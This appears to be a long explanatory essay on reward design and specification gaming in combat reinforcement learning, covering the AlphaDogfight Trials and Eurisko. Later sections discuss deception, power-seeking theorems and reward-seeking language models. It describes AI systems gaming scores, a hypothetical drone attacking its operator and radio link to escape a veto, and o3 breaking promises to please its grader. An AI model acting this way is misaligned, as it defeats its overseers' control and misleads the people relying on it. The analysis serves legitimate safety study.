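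The percentages would also change as enemies adapted. An enemy that learns the agent avoids collisions can make it turn away by flying straight at it, much as Gavin and Bronz's pursuers learned to herd an evader that avoided the boundary.

A reviewer of a finished agent needs the rate of each outcome as well as the average score. If a collision scores zero, an average of 0.55 could come from an agent that wins 55% of its fights and collides in all the others.

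### Penalties that stop the fight

Two Stanford students, Wang and Soatto, ran into the problem of excessive caution in a strategic wargame. *MiniHedgemony*, their project for a reinforcement learning course, simplifies Hedgemony, a game that the research organisation RAND designed to help defence planners think about dividing limited resources between the size, readiness and modernisation of their forces. The project's footer is dated 2025, but the project probably dates from spring 2026, because Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists it alongside work on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026.

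Wang and Soatto varied the reward in a simulated contest while keeping the rules the same. An attacker and a defender move simultaneously for 20 turns, and neither sees everything the other does. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a hand-written opponent, then played frozen past versions of the other side in a small league. One version of the reward used the game's own scoring, another punished bad outcomes more heavily, and a third penalised unnecessary or expensive actions.

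Later versions of both sides consistently beat earlier ones under the game's own scoring. The attacker gained 139.7 Elo points per 100 million training steps and the defender 76.9, and the defender's progress was more erratic. Wang and Soatto conclude that defence is harder to learn because a defender has to prepare for many possible attacks, and they gave the defender twice as many training steps to compensate. The defender may instead have had less left to learn, since its rating started several hundred points higher. Whichever is right, an analyst who gave both sides equal training might mistake an undertrained defender's poor results for evidence that attack has the advantage in war.

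Both penalties led to passive play. Many games ran out of time, and sometimes both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing. Wang and Soatto suggest that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the penalties added a second incentive to be cautious.

Arithmetic suggests that the same thing could happen in games that don't reward caution. If a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −2 and a timeout scores 0, fighting beats a timeout on average only for a side with more than a two-in-three chance of winning. Evenly matched opponents each have a one-in-two chance, so both do better by letting the clock run out. Self-play tends to produce evenly matched opponents, so it is especially prone to this stalemate.

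The experiment is weak evidence against penalties in general. Wang and Soatto don't give the size of their penalty, and a milder one might have worked. They had also planned to compare behaviour only between rewards under which later versions of an agent reliably beat earlier ones, and the penalised agents never met that condition. Training had collapsed partway through under an earlier configuration of their method, so poor learning may explain some of the passivity.

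Passivity isn't always a failure. Wang and Soatto counted timeouts against their agents, but a government studying a border standoff might be pleased to see two sides decline to fight. It would still need to know how those agents respond to an attack, and two agents that have learned to leave each other alone provide little evidence of that.

### A budget for crashes

Lu and Chen had similar trouble with dogfights, which often ended in stalemate once both agents had learned to evade. Adjusting the kill reward and crash penalty by hand was unreliable, because small changes in their relative size could make the agent reckless or timid.

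Their alternative is a hard constraint. The developer sets a crash budget b, the largest acceptable share of fights in which the agent destroys its own aircraft by accident, either by crashing or by overstressing it. Training then looks for the highest-scoring policy that stays within the budget. If R is the agent's average reward and C its crash rate, the task is to maximise R while keeping C at or below b. The method turns this into a single score,

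R − λ(C − b),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a price per crash that adjusts itself. While the agent crashes more often than the budget allows, training keeps raising the price. When the agent is under budget, the price falls, and it reaches zero if the limit makes no difference to the best policy.

In the collision example, a collision limit of 10% would lead the agent to attack head-on in about 62% of fights and cautiously in the rest, which gives a collision rate of exactly 10%. The penalty for each collision would settle at about 3.3 wins, where the two attacks are equally good. With a limit of 20%, the penalty would fall to zero and the agent would always attack head-on. Instead of guessing the penalty, the developer has to decide how many collisions are acceptable, which a commander or a safety board can answer more easily.

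Lu and Chen found that an accident budget of zero made the agent passive, with fewer wins and frequent draws. Moderate budgets gave a much better ratio of kills to losses than no limit. Lu and Chen chose a budget of 0.2, which gave the best ratio and a satisfactory win rate.

That comparison used only the opponents from early training, which were three hand-written bots and some partly trained agents. Lu and Chen then kept the budget at 0.2 for self-play and fine-tuning. Their later tests against unfamiliar opponents measured wins and kill ratios, so we can't tell from them whether accidents stayed below 20%. Accidents may have risen above that level, because the crash rate depends partly on the opponent. An opponent that dives towards the ground can draw a pursuer into accidents that the pursuer's training partners never caused.

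One accident in five fights is also far too many for a real aircraft. A developer could choose a lower number, but the budget would still limit only an average. An agent could meet a 1% budget and still crash every time in one situation out of a hundred. Training also estimates the crash rate with a learned model of the simulator, and the model may be wrong. A limit that must hold on every flight needs a safety layer outside the policy.

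### Rewards that cancel out

Greco's second reward is zero-sum. Each aircraft gets a score for its aim, position, range and closing speed, and the difference between the two scores determines one side's reward and the other's equal loss. An aircraft that leaves the altitude band loses 5,000 points and its opponent gains 5,000. Under the first reward, the opponent gains nothing from such a crash, so it has less reason to force one.

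Greco trained agents with each reward for roughly 2,500 fights and then ran ten test fights. Neither zero-sum agent scored a hit, while the agents with separate scores averaged 6.7 and 2.5 hits. In a harder version, where each agent received only its own flight data, the zero-sum agents again scored no hits and the agents with separate scores averaged 2.5 and 4.0. Greco then trained agents with separate scores for about twenty times as many fights, after which one averaged 15.0 hits and the other 1.7.

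Greco concludes that the non-zero-sum reward made effective dogfighting possible. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two rewards also used different weapons zones. Under the zero-sum reward, the enemy had to be within 900 metres and 15 degrees of the aircraft's nose. The other reward allowed 1,500 metres and 30 degrees, which makes the zone about eighteen times as large by volume. Greco also did no long zero-sum run, so those agents may just have needed more practice.

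Another possible cause, judging from the formulas, is that the zero-sum agents had one less incentive to come close enough to shoot. Both rewards include points for being at a good shooting range. The distance between the two aircraft is the same for both, so they receive equal range points, which cancel out when the zero-sum formula subtracts one score from the other.

Anything that harms both sides equally cancels in the same way. If a collision takes c points from each aircraft, the difference between their scores doesn't change, however large c is, so a reward based only on that difference can't discourage collisions. Similarly, a crisis simulation that scores relative advantage can't discourage a war that ruins both sides equally. In Greco's zero-sum version, two aircraft that crash at the same moment each score 0.

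Scoring each side separately can represent harm to both, but it also lets both collect points without fighting. Under Greco's first reward, two aircraft that stay about 1,200 metres apart each earn up to 0.6 points per step for range alone. Greco calls this "mutual farming" and notes that a zero-sum reward discourages it.

Lu and Chen's design offers a way to combine the two approaches. They treat the fight as a zero-sum game and handle accidents through the crash budget, so a crash can be bad for one side without being good for the other. A developer could give mid-air collisions a budget in the same way. This doesn't preserve the equilibrium guarantee, because each side is penalised for its own accidents and the full scores no longer sum to zero. The developer would also have to include collisions in the list of accidents to be limited, and Lu and Chen's list contains only crashes and structural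 overload.

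## Judging a tournament win: the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, a program trained against a league of opponents beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a public simulated dogfight. DARPA organised the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight at all, and to earn it some respect among fighter pilots. DARPA officials differed on how ready the technology was. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, opened the final by declaring the new tools ready for weapons designers to use. Fortune (2020) quoted Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, as saying that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

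### The contest

Eight teams competed for no prize money: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. One was a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

All the teams used the same simulator. DeMay and colleagues date the first trial to November 2019 and the second to January 2020. In both trials, the teams' agents fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins laboratory, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to one trained by self-play. The pandemic then delayed the final, and the laboratory added an online round in May where the teams' agents fought one another.

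The final ran from 18 to 20 August. The agents again faced the laboratory's opponents on the first day, and each pair of agents fought 20 times on the second. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the first day counted for 20% of the ranking and the second for 80%. The top four advanced to a knockout round on the third day, with 20 fights per match and neither side starting at an advantage. The winner of that round then fought the human pilot.

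| Match on the last day | Kills |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems v. Aurora | 17–2 |
| Heron Systems v. Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v. F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

The ranking below first place depended heavily on the choice of opponents. Lockheed's agent came sixth on the first day and second on the next, so it would have missed the knockout round if only the first day had counted. The date of the tournament also mattered. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron had a big lead in April, but its rivals caught up while its progress stalled. He wasn't sure Heron would have won in June or July.

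The pilot, known only by the call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He didn't score a hit. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) gives the result of the five fights as 15–0, but 15 is the number of valid gun attacks that a Navy squadron commander counted for the machine in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

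### How Heron trained its agent

Heron, a company of about 30 people, called its agent Falco. Darcey described the reward as simple, based mainly on the distance to the target and the angle between the target and the aircraft's nose. The team started with soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm Lockheed used, but stopped making progress and switched to proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each round of training can change the policy.

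Falco trained for about five weeks against the league of 102 agents, which Darcey compared to AlphaStar's league. The agents had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, says this variety enabled Falco to beat every opponent it met.

Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, puts the training at "billions of dogfights", which can't be right. Heron's figure was four billion steps, and Darcey explained that a step is a unit of time, which he thought was a tenth of a second. He also said that Falco had 31 years of flight training. If it had fought a billion dogfights in that time, each would have lasted about one second. At the full 300 seconds per fight, 31 years is enough for about 3.3 million fights, or more if many ended early. (Darcey's figures don't quite agree, since four billion tenths of a second is less than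 13 years.) Every fight was between two simulated F-16s with guns, so a higher total wouldn't show how Falco would handle any other kind of combat.

Falco also issued commands only about ten times a second, because Heron wanted smooth flying. Bell thought most competitors issued fifty. An agent that can't correct its aim as often has to choose a path that will keep the target in front of it, and Bell spoke of planning about three seconds ahead.

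### Why the head-on shots won

Falco's signature tactic was to turn straight towards its opponent, fire as the two aircraft flew at each other, and veer away at the last moment. Nobody at Heron programmed this. Darcey thinks it emerged because the agents in the league had become so good at conventional dogfighting that many fights ended in draws. The agents that won more often had learned to shoot head-on, and Heron kept the winners.

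The simulated gun favoured this tactic. It fired by itself whenever a target was within one degree of the nose, and its damage rate rose as the range closed from 3,000 feet to 500. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 1,000 feet per second, each with perfect aim. By the time they are *d* feet apart, each has inflicted

(3,000 − d)² / 5,000,000

units of damage. This comes to 0.31 units at 1,750 feet, halfway through the firing range, 0.97 at 800 feet and 1.25 at 500 feet. Three quarters of the damage therefore comes in the second half of the approach, and an aircraft that turns away at 800 feet gives up 23% of what it could have inflicted.

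Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. They suspect their training method was the cause. They had given the aircraft ten times the normal health so that the agent got more practice at shooting and evading, which may have taught it to favor its future position over immediate damage. They also hadn't told the agent how much health its opponent had left, so it could break off when it had nearly won.

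Heron's explanation is different. Bell said that both aircraft would be pointing at each other and doing damage, but Lockheed's nose kept slipping out of the one-degree cone. Lockheed's data suggest that range mattered more than steadiness, because its agent scored 7% more shots than Falco but from further away. Darcey gave Janes a third explanation, that Heron had used reinforcement learning for everything from the controls to the tactics, while its rivals used hand-written rules or hybrid designs. The tournament can't settle which explanation is right, because the teams differed in all these ways at once.

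The 16–4 score also makes Falco's advantage look more secure than it was. Falco destroyed Lockheed's agent in the first exchange of most fights, but often had little health left. When Lockheed's agent survived that exchange, it could generally gain and hold a better position. A different agent might have won the tournament if the gun had done less damage at close range.

A real gun would have made the tactic harder, because its shells take time to arrive and a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target. The squadron commander in The War Zone calls the head-on attempt a low-probability shot.

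### Limits that the score left out

Air Force pilots training for dogfights may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. These rules exist mainly to prevent collisions. The separation rule also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

The simulation included neither rule, and Pope and colleagues don't list collision among the ways to lose. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent. It gained nothing directly from passing that close, because the gun did no damage inside 500 feet. But at the closing speed in the example above, an aircraft that holds its aim until 500 feet has half a second left to turn away.

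Javorsek said that both aircraft, including the human pilot's, routinely broke the training limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger began by following the usual rules and then tried to learn from Falco's methods. The simulation penalised neither side for ignoring the rules. A squadron can expect its pilot to follow them again on the next real flight, but Falco had never learned them.

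Breaking the minimum altitude limit, by contrast, did lose the fight. Even so, Bell said that in earlier trials Heron's agents had flown below it almost half the time when they were on the defensive. The team focused on eliminating these crashes for the final. In the fifth fight Banger took the combat down to the minimum altitude, apparently hoping to exploit the old weakness, but Falco stayed above it. The scoring penalty therefore hadn't been enough on its own, and Heron had to notice the remaining crashes and work on preventing them.

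The reward also determined how much risk Falco would take with its own aircraft. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Bell says the reward gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and protecting itself, and Falco would take a head-on pass with a 51% chance of a kill. If the penalty for losing its own aircraft were three times the reward for a kill, Falco would need better than a 75% chance for the pass to increase its reward on average.

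### A good shot in the wrong company

Banger didn't think the head-on shot was a fault. He told Aviation Week that in combat against a single adversary he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". He also thought his training had put him at a disadvantage, because he was uncomfortable flying into a position where he might hit something. Scharre argues more broadly that war isn't fair, and that militaries will welcome machine speed and precision even if a game player would call them cheating.

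Falco's head-on passes would be dangerous in training, where a friendly pilot flies the other aircraft. They could also cause trouble when Falco flies alongside humans. Darcey said that if Falco and a human wingman fought two enemies, Falco would expect the wingman to make head-on passes too. A human wouldn't, and Falco would respond badly. This is predictable, because no agent in the training league ever had a human partner.

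I find both arguments convincing, because they concern different situations. An air force would want an agent that takes the shot against an enemy but not in an exercise. Nothing in Falco's training taught it this distinction, since everything it met was a target. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to give more weight to its own safety, which would make it less likely to risk a collision. But that adjustment wouldn't stop it from firing at an enemy with a friendly aircraft just behind.

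### Whom the conditions favoured

Critics of the 5–0 result often point to the artificial conditions. Most of these did help Falco, but some helped the pilot.

| Condition | Who benefited |
|---|---|
| Exact data on both aircraft at all times | Falco |
| Virtual-reality headset in place of a real view and the feel of flight | Falco |
| Gun that needed no trigger and no aiming ahead | Falco |
| One opponent, guns only, as in training | Falco |
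| No training rules or rules of engagement | Falco |
| No physical strain from hard turns | Banger |
| Learning allowed for the pilot but not for the agent | Banger |

The AI's biggest advantage was probably perfect information. The laboratory tried to give Banger equivalent information through his display, including a marker for an opponent outside his view, but he still had to look at the display and react. CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that with perfect data the kills depended mainly on reaction time at close range, which favours a machine. It adds that one-on-one gunfights are unlikely in future wars because modern missiles and sensors work at much longer distances.

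The simulator put no physical strain on Banger. In the last fight both aircraft turned for a long time at 9 g, nine times the normal force of gravity. In a real aircraft he would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to stay conscious, while the software would not have been affected. A real fight might therefore have been harder for him, though real sensors might also have made it harder for Falco.

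Darcey accepted that Falco had a great advantage over the pilot. He said the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously, and the trials succeeded in that.

### What the win shows about safety

Five fights are a very small sample. An agent with a 60% chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in 13, and an agent that crashed in 40% of its fights would get through five without a crash equally often. The fights against other programs are much better evidence of skill, and the Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco in those.

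**Dependability.** The trials showed that an agent could fly a simulated F-16 well from a range of starting positions. This was progress, since Heron's agents had flown badly until a week before the first trial. Lockheed published the better evidence on crashes. Its submitted agent never broke the altitude limit in 300 test fights, which suggests a crash rate below about 1% against the three opponents in that test.

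None of this shows how either agent would cope with sensor errors or a different aircraft. As a warning, Scharre notes that OpenAI Five, a team of agents, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online matches of the video game Dota 2, but its developers had to modify it by hand whenever an update changed the game.

**Resistance to exploitation.** Falco beat seven other teams' agents, but nobody in the final had trained an opponent solely to beat it. Fights against people came closest to such a test. Banger, who had watched Falco's earlier fights, survived longer in each round. In January 2021, a flight-simulator player called Sungho, or "Ace", who had won an online tournament, fought Falco five times. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that he lost the first several fights and then shot Falco down once, the first kill by a human. Heron commented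 that Sungho had shown a human ability to adapt in real time that AI didn't yet have, and that a best-of-seven match "would have been interesting".

One loss doesn't prove that Falco had a weakness anyone could exploit repeatedly. But Ace found a way to win within five fights, far less practice than an enemy with a captured copy could get.

The trials didn't test **restraint**. They had no border, civilians or friendly aircraft. Falco's close passes show that an agent trained to win may ignore a limit that its score omits, but not that it would have ignored the same limit if Heron had trained it to keep its distance. A basic test would add a third aircraft that neither side may hit and, halfway through the fight, an order to stop. Falco would have failed to follow the order because, as Darcey said, it couldn't accept input from a human.

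## Recognising behaviour that nobody intended

Falco's dangerously close passes and the passive play in Wang and Soatto's wargame both resulted from how the score was set. They are examples of *specification gaming*, in which an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Win rates don't reveal it, because the unintended behaviour is often the reason the agent wins. A tester has to look at how the agent wins, and the evidence to look for depends on whether it exploited the simulator's physics, exploited the contest's rules or misled its opponent.

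### Flaws in the simulated physics

In the best-known case, OpenAI trained small teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders scored 1 point while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

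After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb in, and within another 10 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and ride it across the arena to the shelter.

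This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent move itself whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent gripping the box underneath it moved the box too. A real robot standing on a crate can't move the crate this way because it has nothing outside the crate to push against.

The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Competition produced a counter to the exploit but didn't fix the flaw in the simulator, so the hiders used their preparation time to guard against a threat that doesn't exist outside it. Two dogfighting agents trained in a simulator with an aerodynamic error could likewise learn an attack and a defence that are both useless in the air.

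The reward was a poor guide to these behaviours. The hiders' score kept falling after they had discovered the defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Box surfing appeared as a slight rise in box movement during the main part of the game. The defence appeared as a rise in the number of boxes locked before that part began. A slight rise is easy to overlook, and the researchers call such statistics ambiguous.

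A tester of combat agents can search more directly for physically impossible events. In still air, for example, an aircraft with its engine idle can't climb without losing speed. A program can check every recorded fight for such violations, including ones that no human would spot.

Box surfing appeared roughly 270 million games after the ramp defence, and a review at any point in between would probably have found a stable game with sensible tactics. A review that finds no unintended behaviour in one version of an agent therefore doesn't show that a version trained for longer will have none.

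### Rules that reward the wrong tactic

Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won the national fleet championship of the science-fiction game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Players designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and then fought with it. According to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, quoted in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, an archived discussion among Traveller players, Lenat had Eurisko design fleets and compare them in combat against one another. This resembled self-play, although Eurisko used rules of thumb that it could revise rather than a neural network.

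*Hobby Pages* (2025), a wargaming blog, lists a 1981 fleet of 90 "rocks" and six other ships. The rocks were hollowed-out asteroids, which the rules made cheap to build. The blog dates the fast, unarmoured fleet to 1982, though the blogger could not find its design. Popular accounts in which a swarm of small, agile ships outmanoeuvred slow battleships in 1981 therefore seem to be wrong, probably because they merge the two years.

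According to the blog, a runner-up whose name is lost entered a similar fleet of small, numerous, heavily armoured ships in 1981. The blogger thought this fleet would have beaten every conventional entry. So human players could find the idea, even if most missed it.

The most repeated story about Eurisko is that it destroyed its own damaged ships to stop them slowing the fleet. This would suit the fast fleet of 1982 better than the asteroids of 1981. The story survives mostly in retellings, so the details are uncertain, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a fleet of ten ships moves at the speed of its slowest member, and a hit reduces one ship's speed from 6 to 1. The commander can keep ten ships at speed 1, or destroy the damaged one and have nine at speed 6. If only the result of the battle counts, destroying it may well be the better choice. A rule presumably meant to represent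 ships keeping together would then reward a commander for killing a crew.

Every move here was legal, so a search for impossible physics would find nothing. Recording who fired each shot is more useful, because it would show the fleet attacking itself, where a count of losses would show only one missing ship. A lopsided fleet design, such as 90 asteroids out of 96 ships, is another warning sign. To check whether an advantage comes from a suspect rule, the tester can change the rule slightly, for instance by raising the price of asteroids or awarding points for surviving crews, then train again and see whether the advantage disappears.

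Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the game was for. Lenat wanted to win a tournament and did. A navy that used the same game to decide which ships to build would have learned mainly about the game's prices. The tournament's organisers responded by asking Lenat not to take part in 1983.

### Misleading an opponent, or an audience

Deception needs no flaw in the simulator at all. When one side has information that the other lacks, the best strategy may include bluffing.

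Suppose a drone is equally likely to be carrying a missile or not, and its enemy can't tell which. The drone can withdraw, which scores 0, or approach. If it approaches and the enemy retreats, the drone gains 1 point. If the enemy stands and fights, an armed drone gains 2 points and an unarmed one loses 2. The enemy's score is the negative of the drone's.

A drone that approaches only when armed averages 0.5 points, because the enemy learns to retreat every time. Now let the unarmed drone approach with probability q. Fighting an approaching drone then gives it, on average,

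2(1 − q)/(1 + q)

points, while retreating gives it 1. The two are equal when q = 1/3. At the equilibrium, the unarmed drone bluffs a third of the time, the enemy fights a third of the time, and the drone's average rises to 0.67. Training that rewards only the score will tend to push the drone towards bluffing, and the network needn't represent what its enemy believes.

The tester knows more than the enemy, because the simulator records what each side was hiding. In this example, one approach in four comes from an unarmed drone. The tester can also replay a manoeuvre against a recording of the enemy, which can't react. If the manoeuvre works only when the enemy responds to it, it is a feint or a bluff.

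An air force would usually want an agent that can feint. The law of war permits feints and camouflage but forbids pretending to surrender in order to attack. A reward based only on winning doesn't reflect that distinction. If the simulator included a surrender signal that made enemies hold their fire, the agent could be rewarded as much for faking surrender as for feinting.

Measured evidence that competition makes a system less truthful comes from outside combat, where the systems deceived their audience instead of their opponent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote competing versions of each message. Twenty readers simulated by another language model chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In one variant, they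 also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with that variant.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
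| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The training also made the messages more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

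The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's rate on the same task fell. It is also unclear whether readers rewarded falsehood, since under the simpler form of training Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half but its sales win rate barely moved. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from the extra training rather than the competition. Their results support the fairly narrow worry that a model competing for approval may become less truthful when the people approving can't check the facts.

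### The drone that never killed its operator

In 2023 news outlets reported on a simulated test that never took place, in which a US Air Force drone killed its operator. The story came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. According to PolitiFact, he described a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

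The War Zone added the correction to its original report, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". Vice's *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* also printed that statement. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* dates the Society's notice to 2 June.

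The thought experiment illustrates a scoring mistake, though it is not evidence about any real drone. Suppose there are ten missile sites and the operator forbids strikes on four of them. The table compares three ways of awarding points.

| The drone's behaviour | 1 point per site destroyed | The same, minus 20 for killing the operator | 1 point per approved strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 6 | 6 | 6 |
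| Kills the operator first, then destroys all ten | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cuts the radio link first, then destroys all ten | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first score, the AI gains four points by silencing the operator. The penalty discourages one way of doing this but not the other, and a designer who kept adding penalties would have to think of every way to silence an operator. Awarding points only for approved strikes removes the incentive for both attacks.

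It also creates a new incentive, because the drone could now earn ten points by reporting the four forbidden sites in a way that gets the operator to approve them. Something similar happened to some of the sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*.

A policy could learn the attack in the story only if the simulator contained the operator or the radio tower as something weapons can hit, and if the drone tried the attack at least once during training and collected points for strikes made afterwards. A tester can check each of these conditions before training starts. The AlphaDogfight simulator didn't meet them, because it contained two aircraft and no operator.

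### Does training to win produce a drive for power?

The imaginary drone attacked its operator so that it could destroy a few more missile sites. Some researchers make the broader claim that capable agents will tend to seek power whatever their goal, because power helps with almost any goal. An agent trained to dominate its opponents might seem especially likely to seek it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the broader claim into mathematics. They consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each state carries a reward. They define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

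POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect under R, starting from s. E is the average over many reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a rate per step.

If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3 when γ is close to 1, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Having more options raises the expected value of the best one.

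The theorem is about which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or move to any one of three other permanent states, and the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. These rewards can be shuffled among the states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. In general, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, then for at least half the shuffles of any reward function it is optimal to end up in the larger set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this guarantee, raising it from at least half to at least three-quarters in one of the original paper's examples.

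In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding immediate death is optimal under most possible reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Several of the theorem's assumptions don't fit a trained weapon. It covers optimal policies, but learned policies are rarely optimal. It assumes the agent sees the full state of its world, which a pilot never does. It also gives every shuffle equal weight, whereas developers choose a reward for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower others. Their appendix includes a small world in which the path with more power is optimal only a third of the time.

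A more basic objection is that a dogfighting policy has nothing to seek power over. In its simulator, its options depend on altitude, speed and an intact aircraft. The theorem suggests at most that the agent will try to stay in the air, which its reward already encourages. Its training included nothing about budgets, commanders or off switches, so it has no obvious way to hold a goal about them.

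This objection succeeds against the claim of a general drive for power, but it doesn't rule out specific harmful behaviour. The theorem is about which actions score best, whether or not the network represents a goal. If a simulator contained a radio link and the agent scored higher by cutting it, a policy with no concept of power could still learn to cut it.

The hide-and-seek agents provide some evidence on how far habits learned in competitive training transfer. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated physics. The agents did modestly better than agents without that background on three of the five. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though the hiders had practised building shelters. These tests measured skills rather than motives, but if shelter-building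 hardly transfers between tasks in the same simulator, it would be surprising if a drive to dominate transferred from simulated dogfights to the real world.

### Language models that work out what the grader wants

The objection is weaker for language models. They learn from text that describes operators, evaluations and off switches, so they can represent things that a dogfighting policy can't. None of the language-model experiments described here involved a military system.

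*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model pursues the task or the approval of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. Both motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing.

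They did this to versions saved at different points while OpenAI was training its o3 model by reinforcement learning, in a run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The model had become much more responsive to what it believed would score well, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. Tests on harmless questions of programming style gave a similar result. Over the same training, the model came to side more often with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but its preferences between parties other than the grader changed little.

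Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly coding. The effect may also depend on the model. The blogger vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's, so this result doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to generalise from o3.

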